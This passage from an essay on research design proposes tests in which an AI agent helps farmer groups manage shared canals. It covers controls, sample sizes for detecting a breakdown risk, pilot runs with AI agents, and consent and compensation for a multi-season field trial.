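The players should also have a second, unmonitored task, such as cleaning the canal, to test for crowding out. In half the groups, the agent's model should leave out something the players know, such as a well that one turn refills. The researchers should remove the agent for the last few rounds to see whether the group's own rule still works. They should record total earnings, the poorest player's earnings, and whether the group would invite the agent back.

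The researchers would also have to count the groups in the "propose" condition that vote no, because the ones that vote yes may be more cooperative to begin with. They would need many more groups than the five that faced the quota in the firewood game. Even if no group broke down, they would need 20 groups to rule out, with 95% confidence, a breakdown risk above the 14% limit from the fishery example. If three groups broke down, they would need 53.

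The researchers could try out the design on AI agents first. Törnberg proposes such experiments, in which matched populations of agents work under different institutions. They would be cheap to repeat and could reveal flaws in the game or in the agent's instructions. But Törnberg warns that lessons from human institutions may not hold for AI agents. The reverse is probably also true, because an agent that loses its turn in a simulation has no family to feed and no history with its neighbours.

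Even with real farmers, a game lasts an afternoon, and the players would not have lived for thirty years under the rule they were playing by. A later trial on working canals would have to run for several seasons, including a dry one. The farmers would need to agree beforehand, and somebody would have to promise to compensate them for any harvest lost through the agent's mistakes.
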